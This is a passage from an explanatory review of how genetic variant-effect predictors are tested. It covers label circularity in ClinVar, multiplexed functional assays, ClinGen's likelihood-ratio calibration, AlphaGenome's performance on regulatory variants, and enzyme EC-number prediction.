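The effect can occur even when every label is correct. Suppose 100 variants really are pathogenic, and each has 5 points from other evidence. A predictor recognises 80 of them, and the extra point moves those 80 into the "likely pathogenic" class. The other 20 stay uncertain, so testers leave them out. The test therefore gives the predictor a recall of 100%, when its true recall is 80%.

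Wilcox, Sarmady and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the impact of in silico predictors on clinical variant classification*, measured how often predictor evidence was decisive. They took 727 missense variants that expert panels had classified by July 2019, with a record of the evidence for each. The panels had used predictor evidence for 429 (59%). Wilcox and colleagues removed this evidence and reclassified the variants.

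| Original label | Variants with predictor evidence | Changed label without it | New label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogenic | 149 | 21 (14%) | Likely pathogenic |
| Likely pathogenic | 147 | 36 (24%) | Uncertain |
| Likely benign | 14 | 9 (64%) | Uncertain |
| Benign | 7 | 0 | |

Of the variants with predictor evidence, 66 (15%) changed. The CAGI 6 test is less vulnerable because it used only variants labelled fully pathogenic or benign. By the same calculation, 21 of the panels' 189 pathogenic variants (11%) would not have qualified for such a test without predictor evidence. The share may be larger for recent labels, because newer recommendations let high scores from some predictors count as more than supporting evidence. Rastogi and colleagues acknowledge that the use of predictors in labelling could have inflated their results, but do not estimate by how much. The effect would be hard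 to estimate for the HGMD variants, because researchers may use a predictor to choose which variant to publish without mentioning it.

Laboratories also rely on predictors more for some diseases than for others. The Spanish heart unit moved 144 variants to likely benign, and for 119 of them it used a predictor's benign result alongside frequency. In the neurodevelopmental registry, updated predictions were the main reason for only 3 of 89 upgrades. A time-split test on neurodevelopmental genes should therefore be less affected by this feedback than one on heart disease genes.

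Predictor scores may soon influence more of the labels used to test predictors. Tejura and colleagues propose classifying variants from predictor scores and multiplexed assays alone, and report that this would resolve 75% of 16,115 uncertain variants in 40 genes. The resulting classifications conflicted with existing labels for fewer than 1% of variants with known labels. If laboratories adopt the method, patients will get answers sooner, but ClinVar will contain many more labels that testers can't use to judge those predictors fairly.

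Rastogi and colleagues want databases to record the evidence behind every label. Testers could then recalculate the labels without predictor evidence. Wilcox and colleagues did this and were left with 237 variants, 167 pathogenic and 70 benign, whose labels did not depend on a predictor.

Predictors can also be tested without disease labels. *Benchmarking of variant pathogenicity prediction methods using a population genetics approach* uses singletons, variants that appear only once in a large population database. Because selection keeps harmful variants rare, a group of variants that a predictor rates as very harmful should contain an unusually high proportion of singletons. By this measure, REVEL and another meta-predictor, CADD, were best at separating extremely harmful variants from moderately harmful ones. The method can't show whether any single variant is harmful, and it is likely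 to be weak for diseases that begin after people have had children, because selection acts less on the variants that cause them.

CAGI's seventh round closed on September 30, 2025, but no full assessment of this challenge appears to have been published yet. According to CAGI's *Annotate all missense* (2025), the organisers will score the predictions against new laboratory measurements as well as new disease labels.

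## Can laboratory assays stand in for missing diagnoses?

A laboratory can measure what a variant does to a protein without waiting for a patient who carries it. Sequencing finds too many variants to test one at a time, so researchers use multiplexed assays, which measure the effects of thousands of variants of one gene at once. The measurements don't depend on ClinVar labels, so researchers can use them to test predictors as well as to help classify variants.

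### From a pool of variants to a score

*Why variant effect predictors and multiplexed assays agree and disagree* (Livesey and Marsh, 2026) describes an assay of MSH2, a gene whose protein helps to repair mismatched letters in DNA. Inherited faults in MSH2 cause Lynch syndrome, which greatly increases the risk of cancer. The assay starts with a pool of copies of the gene, each with a different amino acid change. A virus carries the copies into human cells that have no working MSH2. The researchers then add a drug that kills cells in which mismatch repair works, so cells with a damaging variant survive and multiply. Sequencing the gene copies in the surviving cells shows which variants have become more common.

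The score is usually the logarithm of that change. If a variant makes up 1 in 10,000 copies before the drug and 8 in 10,000 afterwards, its score is log₂(8) = 3. To interpret a 3, researchers compare it with the scores of variants whose effects are easy to guess, such as synonymous variants, which change the DNA but not the protein, and truncating variants, which cut the protein short. The 2025 paper *Combining multiplexed functional data to improve variant classification* notes that the scores of normal and damaging variants usually overlap somewhat, so any cut-off misclassifies a few variants.

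Other assays select cells differently. Livesey and Marsh sorted 99 published sets of scores into five kinds:

| Kind of assay | What it measures | Sets of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Whether the protein does one particular job, such as switching on another gene | 46 |
| Fitness | Whether cells that depend on the protein keep growing | 19 |
| Binding | Whether the protein attaches to its partner, such as another protein or DNA | 17 |
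| Stability | How much correctly folded protein the cell contains | 9 |
| Trafficking | Whether the protein reaches the right place, such as the cell surface | 8 |

An assay can miss damage it doesn't measure. VAMP-seq, a common assay of protein stability, attaches a fluorescent tag to the protein, sorts cells by brightness and sequences each group. It gave normal-looking scores to many variants in the active site of parkin, a protein linked to Parkinson's disease, probably because these variants stop parkin from working without making it unstable.

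Most assays also use an extra copy of the gene, often one without the stretches that a cell removes by splicing. Such a copy can't reveal a splicing fault. Saturation genome editing avoids this problem by writing each variant into the gene's normal place in the genome. Tejura and colleagues used it on seven genes, in human cells with a single set of chromosomes, where no healthy second copy can mask the damage. The method covers single-letter changes and works only on genes that the cells need to survive.

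The variant A1823T in the cancer gene BRCA1 replaces the alanine at position 1,823 with threonine. It is pathogenic and probably disrupts splicing. The genome-editing assay showed that it was damaging, but assays that used an already spliced copy of the gene did not. Nine of the ten predictors that Livesey and Marsh examined also missed it.

### Ranking 97 predictors

*Variant effect predictor correlation with functional assays is reflective of clinical classification* (Livesey and Marsh, 2025) used assays of 36 proteins to rank 97 predictors while limiting circularity. The study excluded every variant in ClinVar or in gnomAD, a large database of variants from the general population, because developers often train predictors on both. It also compared scores within one protein at a time, which avoids gene-level circularity. Five predictors were trained on assay data, so the study excluded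 their training proteins when evaluating them.

The measure was Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two methods rank the variants in the same order and 0 if their rankings are unrelated. For each protein, the team compared every pair of predictors on the variants that both scored, and counted a win for the one with the higher correlation. CPT-1, which combines two older models with data on protein structure, won 92.8% of its comparisons and AlphaMissense won 90.7%, a gap small enough to be due to chance.

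The team then ranked 83 of the predictors by how well they separated pathogenic ClinVar variants from gnomAD variants in 819 proteins. The correlation between win rates in the two tests was 0.978 for the 31 predictors that had used no human variants and 0.839 for the 46 trained on disease labels, directly or through another predictor. SNPred and MetaRNN came first and second in the clinical test but only 13th and 18th against the assays. Both had trained on ClinVar, and the clinical test did not exclude their training variants, so circularity probably explains most of the difference. They might also have learned something about disease that assays don't measure. But VARITY, which was trained on disease labels with unusual care to avoid circularity, did about equally well in both tests.

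Assays can therefore stand in for diagnoses when the question is which predictor is better. But the correlation of 0.978 was calculated across predictors ranging from very weak to the best, so it doesn't guarantee that assays rank the best ones correctly. A predictor can also rank highly without being accurate. The best predictor for each protein had an average correlation with the assay of 0.58, and for some proteins only about 0.3. The 0.58 is probably too high, because where a protein had several sets of assay scores, Livesey and Marsh kept the set that agreed best with the predictors.

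Assays may also become less independent tests as developers use them to choose between models. Developers picked ESM-1v, a protein language model, from several candidates partly because it matched assay data well.

### Where predictors and assays go wrong

In their 2026 study, Livesey and Marsh compared ten leading predictors with assays of 40 proteins. The average correlations were:

| Comparison | Average correlation |
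|---|---|
| One predictor with another | 0.84 |
| One assay with another assay of the same protein (18 proteins) | 0.61 |
| A predictor with an assay | 0.43 |

Predictors agree so well partly because nearly all rely on conservation, meaning how little a position has changed in evolution. Their errors are therefore likely to be correlated. The 0.61 means that assays are an imperfect standard for checking predictions. Assays disagree partly because of noise and partly because one may measure stability and another binding.

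Activity assays recognised pathogenic variants about as well as the leading predictors did. For each of the other four kinds of assay, the typical assay did worse than all ten predictors, although individual assays ranged from very good to very poor.

The team located the disagreements by putting both sets of scores on a common scale and subtracting one from the other. In 97 of the 99 data sets, predictors that use no human data rated variants as more harmful, relative to the assay, at more conserved positions. Predictors also gave relatively high scores to variants buried inside the protein, while assays gave relatively high scores to variants in disordered regions, which have no fixed shape and often change quickly in evolution. These comparisons don't show which method is right, so the team also examined variants with a known effect.

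The A53T variant in SNCA, the gene for alpha-synuclein, causes Parkinson's disease, but all five of the predictors that use no human data rated it as relatively harmless. Among 1,051 related protein sequences, 401 have the variant's threonine at this position and only 84 have the normal human alanine. A model that relies on conservation will therefore treat threonine as acceptable. Selection against the variant may be weak in humans because the disease usually begins late in life.

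A yeast assay was probably wrong about P572L, a variant of MTHFR, a gene in which severe faults cause developmental delay and intellectual disability. Yeast carrying the human gene with this variant grew well, which suggested the variant was harmless. But every predictor rated it as harmful, and an earlier experiment in a human expression system had found only about 3% of normal activity. Noise or a difference between yeast and human cells could explain the assay's result.

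Disease labels can't always settle conflicts between predictors and assays. All ten predictors rated the MSH2 variant S612P as harmful, but an MSH2 assay found it harmless. ClinVar lists the variant as likely benign, but the evidence for that label included the same assay.

### From a score to a probability

Before a laboratory can count a score towards a diagnosis, it needs to know how much the score should change the probability of disease. That depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the share of pathogenic variants with that score divided by the share of benign variants with that score. If 56.1% of pathogenic variants and 3% of benign variants score as badly as a patient's variant, the ratio is 56.1 / 3 = 18.7.

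The calculation also needs a prior, the probability that the variant is pathogenic before anyone looks at the score. It uses odds, which are the probability of something divided by the probability of its opposite:

odds = probability / (1 − probability)  
new odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds  
new probability = new odds / (1 + new odds)

A prior of 10% means odds of 0.1 / 0.9 = 0.111. Multiplying by 18.7 gives 2.08, and 2.08 / 3.08 is about 68%. The same score leads to very different conclusions if the prior changes:

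| Prior | Prior odds | Odds after a ratio of 18.7 | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0101 | 0.189 | 16% |
| 4.41% | 0.0461 | 0.863 | 46% |
| 10% | 0.111 | 2.08 | 68% |
| 32.2% | 0.475 | 8.88 | 90% |

The ratio of 18.7 comes from the guidelines' points system, in which each point multiplies the odds by the same factor (Zeiberg, Tejura and colleagues, 2025, *Gene-based calibration of high-throughput functional assays for clinical variant classification*). With a prior of 10%, very strong evidence (8 points) has to multiply the odds by 350. One point therefore multiplies them by 350^(1/8) = 2.08, and strong evidence (4 points) by √350 = 18.7. Six points multiply the odds by about 81, which raises the probability from 10% to 90%, the minimum for "likely pathogenic".

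### How ClinGen sets the thresholds

ClinGen, a consortium that develops standards for interpreting variants, uses this arithmetic to decide which predictor scores count as evidence. Pejaver, Byrne and colleagues (2022), in *Calibration of computational tools for missense variant pathogenicity classification and ClinGen recommendations*, calibrated 13 predictors on 11,834 ClinVar variants, after removing variants that the developers were known to have used in training. They estimated the prior by measuring how many rare gnomAD variants in disease genes resemble known pathogenic ones. The answer was 4.41%, well below the 10% that others had assumed from clinical experience. With a lower prior, the evidence has to be stronger to reach the same final probability:

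| Strength of evidence | Points | Ratio needed, prior of 10% | Ratio needed, prior of 4.41% | REVEL score, using 4.41% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 1 | 2.08 | 2.41 | 0.644 |
| Moderate | 2 | 4.33 | 5.79 | 0.773 |
| Strong | 4 | 18.7 | 33.5 | 0.932 |
| Very strong | 8 | 350 | 1,124 | not reached |

To find the thresholds, the team moved a window along each predictor's scale and calculated the likelihood ratio from the labelled variants inside it. They repeated this on 10,000 random resamples of the data and used a cautious estimate. A score counts as strong evidence only if the ratio is high enough at that score and at every higher one. REVEL scores of 0.290 or less count as evidence that a variant is benign, and scores between 0.290 and 0.644 don't count as evidence. The thresholds performed well on 9,114 variants that ClinVar added later.

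The developers' thresholds did much worse. CADD's usual cut-off of 20 flagged 65% of the rare gnomAD variants as harmful. The likelihood ratio at that score was 0.16, which is moderate evidence that a variant is benign. *A comprehensive framework for the interpretation of TTN missense variants* (2026) reported that AlphaMissense also needed stricter thresholds than its developers recommended.

*Assessment of the evidence yield for the calibrated PP3/BP4 computational recommendations* (2024) applied ClinGen's rules to the genomes of 300 people with rare diseases and found a median of one rare variant per person with strong evidence of harm. Some geneticists had worried that the rules would produce too much strong evidence. Under the rules, laboratories must choose a predictor before seeing its score, because picking the most convincing of several scores would exaggerate the evidence.

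Each assay data set needs its own calibration because assay scores have no common scale. Under ClinGen's existing method, a cut-off divides normal from abnormal results, and every variant beyond it receives the same number of points. Zeiberg and colleagues point out that this gives too much weight to variants just past the cut-off and too little to extreme ones. They fitted curves to 24 sets of scores so that the evidence could increase with the score. With these curves, only 60% of the variants that the original researchers had called abnormal received any evidence of harm.

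The choice of known variants also matters. *'Truthsets' for clinical validation of large-scale functional assays* (Allen, Rowlands and colleagues, 2026) sets out recommendations from a British network of cancer geneticists. They recommend validating an assay only on missense variants if it will mainly help to interpret missense variants, because truncating and synonymous variants are easier to tell apart and including them can make the assay look too accurate. But known benign missense variants are scarce. One assay of the cancer gene PTEN had 205 known pathogenic variants and only 8 benign ones. If one of those eight scores as abnormal, the likelihood ratio can't be higher than 1 / 0.125 = 8. If none does, the simple ratio is infinite. ClinGen's formula includes a correction that reduces the evidence from such small sets.

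A normal assay result is weaker evidence than an abnormal one, since a variant may do damage that the assay doesn't measure. This will matter more under the next version of the guidelines, which Allen and colleagues say will let an assay contribute from −8 to +8 points. A total of −1 will be enough for "likely benign", so a single weak result could decide the label. Tejura and colleagues already use that threshold. About 5% of their benign reclassifications depended on one point from one source, and they warn that relying on evidence this weak would miss about 40% of pathogenic variants. Their method contradicted ClinVar on 67 known variants, 62 of which were pathogenic variants that it classified as benign.

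### Other genes and other populations

A threshold that is right on average can be wrong for a particular gene. *Gene- and domain-aware calibration increases the clinical utility of variant effect predictors* (Chen, Fayer and colleagues, 2026) reports estimated priors for 648 genes, ranging from nearly 0% to 32.2%. Predictors also behave differently from gene to gene. REVEL scores tend to be high throughout MSH2, so the genome-wide thresholds assign evidence of harm to some harmless variants. Those thresholds gave 53% of the known MSH2 variants evidence in the right direction, compared with 93% when REVEL was calibrated for MSH2 alone.

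That comparison may be too favourable, because laboratories often use predictors to assign the labels. The team therefore ran another test on variants that expert panels could classify without predictors. Gene-specific thresholds did at least as well as genome-wide ones in 12 of 16 genes. Only 132 genes, about 3% of those linked to disease, had enough labelled variants to set their own thresholds. For the others, the team pooled protein regions with similar patterns of scores. Pooling improved on the genome-wide thresholds in only 7 of 14 genes in the test without predictor evidence.

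The prior is often uncertain. Zeiberg and colleagues estimated it at about 2% for their MSH2 data, while ClinGen assumes 10% in its rules for assays of that gene. A likelihood ratio of 18.7 would give a probability of 28% with the lower prior and 68% with the higher one.

The prior also depends on who takes the test. The 10% figure is based on experience with clinical sequencing, where patients usually have symptoms or a family history. The prior is lower for a healthy person who has their genome sequenced out of curiosity, so the same variant with the same score is less likely to be pathogenic.

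Comparing ancestry groups raises a similar problem. *Ancestry-specific performance of variant effect predictors in clinical variant classification* (Hoffing, Zeiberg and colleagues, 2026) used data from 425,978 UK Biobank participants. People of African ancestry had an average of 161 rare missense variants in genes linked to disease, compared with 94 for people of European ancestry. In tests on variants with known labels, the predictors' accuracy seemed to differ between Europeans and almost every other group, but most of the differences disappeared when the team compared variants of similar frequency, leaving 5 significant results out of 42. The European samples were much larger and so contained more extremely rare variants, which predictors classify more accurately. The matching is imperfect because the frequencies are uncertain for the smaller groups.

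A score can be equally accurate in every ancestry group and still imply different probabilities of disease. The number of variants with strong evidence of harm was almost constant across groups, at 1.6 to 1.8 per person. If people of all ancestries carry about the same number of harmful variants, but those of African ancestry carry more harmless rare ones, then each of their rare variants has a lower prior probability of being harmful. The same score would then imply a lower probability that the variant causes disease.

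## How are predictions about non-coding DNA checked?

More than 98% of the variants found in people are non-coding, meaning they lie outside the DNA that encodes proteins. Some non-coding DNA controls when and where genes are active, so a variant there can change how much of a protein a cell makes without changing the protein itself. The effect may be limited to one tissue. Sequence-to-function models are built to predict such effects from the DNA sequence alone.

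### From a million letters to a score

*Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026) presents Google DeepMind's AlphaGenome, the leading model of this kind. The model takes about a million letters of DNA and predicts what laboratory instruments would measure along them. Its main output is gene expression, the amount of RNA a cell makes from a gene. It also predicts splicing and which stretches of DNA are open to the proteins that switch genes on and off. For human DNA, it gives 5,930 sets of predictions, each for one kind of measurement in one tissue or cell type. Two earlier models, Enformer and Borzoi, take roughly 200,000 and 500,000 letters and give coarser results.

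To score a variant, a user runs the model twice, once with the original letter and once with the new one. *Evaluating sequence-to-function deep learning models for ancestry-stratified regulatory variant effect prediction* gives the formula for gene expression, where each "expression" is the average prediction over the parts of the gene that remain after splicing:

score = ln(expression with new letter + 0.001) − ln(expression with original letter + 0.001)

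If the predicted expression falls by 25%, from 12 to 9, the score is ln(9.001/12.001), or −0.29. The score is a prediction about RNA and doesn't indicate whether the change causes disease.

### Unseen stretches of genome

The easiest test is to leave part of the genome out of training, then compare the model's predictions for that part with real measurements. Avsec and colleagues did this with versions of AlphaGenome trained on three-quarters of the reference genome and tested on the remaining quarter. AlphaGenome beat the best outside model in 22 of 24 comparisons.

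This test has plenty of data, but it mostly compares one gene with another. Two genes differ at thousands of positions, and a model can learn what an active gene generally looks like without learning what happens when a single letter changes. The review *Toward generalizable and interpretable AI in regulatory genomics* (Nagai, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) concludes that models which do well on unseen regions still give inconsistent results for genetic variation.

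AlphaGenome also uses a different version of the model to score variants. That version was trained to imitate models trained on the whole reference genome, so none of its variant tests involve a region entirely held out from training. This is less serious than the circularity in disease predictors, because the training measurements were matched only to the reference sequence and did not include the effects of individual variants.

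### Variants linked to expression

Researchers can also compare gene expression in people with and without a variant. If carriers tend to have higher or lower expression of a nearby gene, the variant is called an expression quantitative trait locus, or eQTL. The data usually come from GTEx, a project that measured RNA in about 50 tissues from nearly 1,000 donors.

People inherit neighbouring variants together. If nearly everyone with variant A also has variant B, 2,000 letters away, and carriers of both have higher expression, researchers can't tell from the data which variant is responsible. A statistical method called fine-mapping gives each candidate a probability of being the cause. If every variant in a truth set has a probability of 90%, about one in ten is the wrong variant, and a model that correctly gives it a low score is penalised.

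On fine-mapped GTEx variants, AlphaGenome's AUC for predicting whether expression goes up or down was 0.80, compared with 0.75 for Borzoi. At a cut-off where 90% of the predicted directions were right, AlphaGenome covered 41% of the variants and Borzoi 19%. But these figures are for variants already assumed to affect expression. Distinguishing causal variants from others at similar distances from the gene is harder, and AlphaGenome's AUC for this was only 0.68, about the same as Borzoi's. Training an extra model on AlphaGenome's scores raised the AUC to 0.75.

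AlphaGenome was also poor at predicting the size of an effect. Across 17,675 eQTLs, its scores had a correlation of 0.50 with the measured effects, but only 0.10 when Avsec and colleagues ignored direction and compared just the sizes. Most of the 0.50 therefore came from predicting the direction correctly.

### Reporter assays

A massively parallel reporter assay tests a variant separately from the neighbouring variants usually inherited with it. Researchers synthesise thousands of short pieces of DNA, with and without a variant, attach each to a reporter gene, and measure how much RNA the reporter makes in living cells. Any difference must come from the variant or from noise. However, each piece is only a few hundred letters long and lacks its usual surroundings, including distant DNA that may strengthen or cancel the effect.

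Avsec and colleagues tested AlphaGenome on reporter data from an earlier CAGI challenge. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.57 with the measurements, similar to older models. Pangolin, a specialised model, outperformed AlphaGenome on another reporter assay, which measured splicing. This was the only one of their 26 variant tests in which another model did better.

An independent test gave much weaker results. Salomon, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Massively parallel characterization and predictive modelling of neuronal regulatory variation*, tested 38,968 variants in human neurons grown from stem cells and found a significant effect for 1,018, or 2.6%. They then checked whether several predictors could pick out those 1,018. The second measure in the table is roughly the average precision over all cut-offs. Guessing would give 0.026.

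| Predictor | AUC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| CADD | 0.52 | 0.029 |
| Enformer and AlphaGenome | 0.57 to 0.58 | about 0.034 |
| ChromBPNet, trained on open DNA in the same kind of neuron | 0.58 | 0.064 |
| AlphaGenome's network with a new final stage, trained on this assay | 0.78 | 0.27 |

The second row probably understates what AlphaGenome can do. Salomon and colleagues averaged its predicted changes over all tissues and types of measurement, which dilutes an effect specific to neurons. Most of the DNA pieces also had little activity for a variant to alter. Among variants in the most active pieces, the AUC rose to about 0.72.

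The last row suggests that AlphaGenome's network contains useful information that its standard scores don't capture. Genomics x AI's *Adapting AlphaGenome to MPRA data* describes similar gains on two other reporter data sets. But a model trained and tested on the same assay can also learn patterns specific to that assay, so the 0.78 may not hold for genes in their normal place in the genome.

Users also need to know whether a score indicates the same size of effect everywhere in the genome. *Distance-Dependent Miscalibration of AlphaGenome Regulatory Effect Scores Against Experimental Ground Truth* (2026) compared AlphaGenome's predictions with reporter measurements of 20,549 variants in 15 regulatory regions. Close to the start of a gene, the predicted effects were typically spread 2.3 times as widely as the measured ones. In regions at least 10,000 letters away, they were spread a tenth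 as widely. Ranking all the variants together by raw score gave an AUC of about 0.56, where 0.5 is chance.

Some of this mismatch must come from the assay. It puts every piece of DNA beside the reporter gene, including one that is normally 123,000 letters from the gene it controls, so even a perfect model of the natural gene would predict smaller effects than the assay measures. Raw scores still can't be compared directly across distances, because a score of 0.1 is ordinary near a gene and extreme far from it. AlphaGenome's developers don't recommend a cut-off for calling a variant harmful, and without a stable scale a laboratory can't convert the scores into likelihood ratios as it can for REVEL.

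In the same study, the author entered a well-known cancer mutation into AlphaGenome's online service using its position in an older reference genome. The mutation's original letter did not match the letter at that position in GRCh38, but the service returned a score with no error message.

### Editing the natural gene

The most direct test is to change the DNA where it normally sits and measure the gene's activity. In one approach, researchers block an enhancer, a stretch of DNA that boosts a gene from a distance, and see whether the gene's expression falls. Avsec and colleagues tested AlphaGenome on a published collection of such experiments. It linked enhancers to their genes almost as well as a model trained specifically for that task, but it underestimated the influence of very distant enhancers. Because these experiments block a whole enhancer, they don't show the effect of changing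 a single DNA letter.

Base editors can change single letters of DNA, but only at a few sites and in cells that grow well in the laboratory. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) used one on RHD, the gene that makes blood Rh-positive or Rh-negative, in *AlphaGenome-enabled analysis of non-coding regulatory variants*. They edited two sites 12 letters apart in a line of blood cancer cells. Editing the site where AlphaGenome predicted a large drop in expression caused a large drop, and editing the site with a low score had a much smaller effect.

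This is a real success because the team made the predictions before the measurements. But two sites are too few to give an accuracy rate. The gene editor also changed some neighbouring DNA letters at the high-scoring site, so the drop can't be attributed to a single variant.

### Predicting differences between people

If a model can predict how variants affect expression, it should be able to predict from two people's genomes which of them has more RNA from a given gene. In 2023, *Personal transcriptome variation is poorly explained by current genomic deep learning models* tested this on four leading models, using data from people whose DNA and RNA had both been sequenced. The models explained little of the variation between people, and often predicted high expression for the people who had low expression. The same models were good at predicting which genes are more active than others, so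 their success on unseen stretches of genome was misleading.

AlphaGenome's developers did not run this test, but others have. *AlphaGenome Enhances Personal Gene Expression Prediction but Retains Key Limitations* (Shen, 2025) used 300 genes and the genomes of 953 GTEx donors. For each gene in each tissue, it calculated the correlation between predicted and measured expression across donors.

| Model | Positive correlations | Negative correlations | Share positive |
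|---|---|---|---|
| Enformer | 1,557 | 1,873 | 45% |
| AlphaGenome | 2,459 | 971 | 72% |

Enformer predicted the direction no better than chance. AlphaGenome did clearly better, but it still got the direction wrong in more than a quarter of cases. It also did worse overall than simple statistical models that Shen trained separately on each gene.

Li, Luo and Huang (2026), in *xDecoder unlocks the potential of genomic foundation models*, reached a similar conclusion with 200 genes and 100 people from another collection. AlphaGenome was the best of the models not trained on individuals. Its correlation was significant for 64 genes, though about 20 would pass the threshold by chance. For the immune gene HLA-DQA1, AlphaGenome's correlation was −0.15, whereas a model that Li and colleagues trained on 50 people's DNA and RNA reached 0.74.

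However, training on individuals helps only for the genes in the training data. When Li and colleagues tested their models on other genes, none was reliable, and using 250 people instead of 50 made no difference. In *A scalable approach to investigating sequence-to-function predictions from personal genomes*, Spiro, Tu and colleagues (2026) explain that this happens because the trained models mostly learn which variants go with high or low expression of a particular gene, rather than rules that apply to other genes.

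The comparison with gene-by-gene statistical models is somewhat unfair to AlphaGenome, because those models can succeed by using any variant that people inherit along with the causal one, while AlphaGenome has to identify the causal variant itself. Even the statistical models have modest correlations, averaging about 0.22 in Li's data, because much of the variation between people doesn't come from common variants near the gene. The limits of the test therefore partly explain AlphaGenome's low correlations, but they explain its predictions in the wrong direction less well.

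### A score for nine billion changes

In September 2026, Google DeepMind released predictions for all of the about 9 billion possible single-letter changes in the human genome. *AlphaGenome Atlas* (2026) also introduces the AVI score, which combines AlphaGenome with AlphaMissense to give each variant one number. According to Fortune (2026), a score of 10 puts a variant in the top 10% for predicted impact, and a score of 30 puts it in the top 0.1%.

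These scores are ranks, so about 9 million changes will score 30 or more however many of them are harmful. NIHR Exeter Biomedical Research Centre's *Exeter researcher pioneers AlphaGenome Atlas* (2026) says that the higher the score, the more likely a variant is to cause disease. That may be true on average, but the score doesn't give the probability that a variant causes disease.

Early users have had some good results. A team led from the Broad Institute used the AVI score to search for overlooked variants in people with undiagnosed rare diseases. The team found a variant in DNM1, a gene linked to severe epilepsy, and AlphaGenome predicted that it would create a false splice site. In laboratory screens, nearby variants had similar effects. At the University of Exeter, Gareth Hawkes grouped rare variants by their predicted effects in the genomes of over 54,000 UK Biobank participants and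 found 22% more links between non-coding variants and human traits than he otherwise would have. Grouping by the predictions should not have helped if they were mostly noise, so this is reasonable evidence that they are informative about variants in bulk. It doesn't show how often the prediction for a single variant is right, and DeepMind's announcement features cases that worked, as announcements usually do.

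Randolph and Hall report in *New Google DeepMind atlas could transform our understanding of genetic diseases* that Jonathan Sebat, a psychiatric geneticist in San Diego, expects the Atlas to save his laboratory a lot of computing. They also describe the Atlas as "far less accurate" than the AlphaFold database, and Žiga Avsec, DeepMind's genomics lead, calls it a starting point. David Kelley, who has worked with the developers on an earlier model, told Scientific American that AlphaGenome was "incremental but real progress". According to the same article, the model may predict no effect for a variant that has one. Murphy, Nagai and Koo (2026), in *Predicting non-coding variant effects with AlphaGenome*, want more rigorous tests on distant control regions and on combinations of variants. The Atlas does not cover combinations because it changes one letter at a time.

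The enthusiasts and the sceptics mostly have different uses in mind. A researcher who tests the top few candidates in the laboratory can tolerate many wrong predictions, but a doctor who relies on one score can't. DeepMind says AlphaGenome has not been validated for any clinical use. Nobody can test 9 billion changes, so validation would have to rely on samples.

### AlphaGenome 2 and recall at 90% precision

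The first AlphaGenome was trained mainly on measurements of whole tissues and cell lines, and it was poor at distinguishing closely related cell types. AlphaGenome 2 was also trained on measurements of individual cells, including the RNA of 107 million human cells. In *AlphaGenome 2 predicts regulatory activity and variant effects across cell states*, Gayoso, Mottram and colleagues report that it doubles the recall of causal single-cell eQTLs at 90% precision, compared with specialised models and a version of the first AlphaGenome given extra training on the same data.

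A single-cell eQTL is a variant linked to gene expression in one type of cell rather than a whole tissue. To calculate recall at 90% precision, testers raise the score cut-off until nine out of ten variants above it are causal according to the truth set, then work out what share of all the causal variants is above it. This measure suits a laboratory that can tolerate few failed experiments. Doubling the recall gives twice as many true leads at the same failure rate.

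But a doubling could be from 5% to 10% or from 40% to 80%, and in the first case the model would still miss nine out of ten causal variants. As with disease predictors, precision also depends on the mix of variants tested. In this made-up example, a model catches 18% of causal variants and wrongly flags 2% of the others:

| | Causal variants | Other variants | Causal, flagged | Others, flagged | Precision |
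|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test with equal numbers | 1,000 | 1,000 | 180 | 20 | 90% |
| Search where 1 in 100 is causal | 1,000 | 99,000 | 180 | 1,980 | 8% |

The model and its cut-off are the same in both rows. A laboratory searching a patient's genome is closer to the second.

The truth set has the same weaknesses as other eQTL data. Gayoso and colleagues write that eQTL studies don't clearly separate causal variants from their neighbours, have little power to detect the effects of rare variants, and cover few tissues. The test therefore largely leaves out the rare variants that most need a prediction. The independent studies of reporter assays and personal genomes all used the first AlphaGenome, so they can't show whether the new model has corrected the first one's errors in predicting the direction of an effect.

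## How are predicted protein functions and structures checked?

Researchers can check a predicted protein structure against a measured one, but they often have nothing comparable for function. A protein's function is what it does in a living cell, which usually takes several kinds of experiment to determine. The problem is clearest for enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions, because a standard code describes what each one does.

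### The four digits of an EC number

The code is called an Enzyme Commission (EC) number, and its four parts run from general to specific. Malate dehydrogenase, for example, is EC 1.1.1.37. The first part gives one of seven types of reaction, and 1 means that the enzyme moves electrons from one molecule to another. The second and third parts add detail about the chemistry, which here is the transfer of electrons from an alcohol group to NAD or NADP, two common helper molecules. The fourth part usually identifies the substrate, the molecule that the enzyme acts on. Lactate dehydrogenase does the same chemistry on lactate and is EC 1.1.1.27, so a prediction can have the first three parts right and still be wrong about the reaction.

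An EC number describes a reaction, not a protein, so enzymes with unrelated sequences can share one. If biologists know only the general chemistry, they replace the last digits with a dash, as in 2.7.1.-. Software can misread these incomplete codes. *ENZYMAP* describes an early study which found that KEGG, a database of metabolic pathways, had linked 58 of 135 *E. coli* genes with incomplete codes to the wrong reactions. KEGG had matched the genes to reactions only because they shared an incomplete code.

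### Copying from the nearest relative

Software that copies labels between similar proteins usually uses the program BLAST to find the closest known sequence. *CARE* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that two natural proteins are likely to share a function if more than about 40% of their amino acids match. Below that, copying becomes much less reliable.

Newer tools use a protein language model to turn each sequence into a list of numbers, called an embedding. A second network, trained on enzymes with known EC numbers, converts the embedding into an EC number. CLEAN instead arranges the embeddings so that enzymes with the same EC number are close together, and gives a new protein the EC number of its nearest neighbours. It still copies the EC number from related proteins, but it uses a learned measure of how closely two proteins are related.

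Yang and colleagues compared CLEAN with BLAST and with Foldseek, which searches for similar structures instead of similar sequences. The table gives the share of proteins for which each tool got all four digits right and, in brackets, the share for which it got the first three right.

| Test proteins | BLAST | Foldseek | CLEAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 560 that are 30% to 50% identical to a training protein | 81% (88%) | 80% (87%) | 80% (88%) |
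| 432 that are less than 30% identical | 51% (60%) | 55% (68%) | 55% (69%) |
| 148 that databases had previously mislabelled | 35% (71%) | 41% (82%) | 32% (74%) |

The language model has little or no advantage over a conventional search on this test. All three tools do worst at predicting the fourth digit of the EC number for previously mislabelled enzymes, many of which probably have close relatives that act on a different substrate. The test is also easier than real discovery, because every EC number in it appeared in the training data.

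The last digit of an enzyme's code is still difficult to predict. *EZpred*, a November 2026 paper on a newer predictor, describes a fungal enzyme with two activities. The new tool found both, which none of eight older tools did, but it also predicted a false third code that differed from a correct one only in the last digit.

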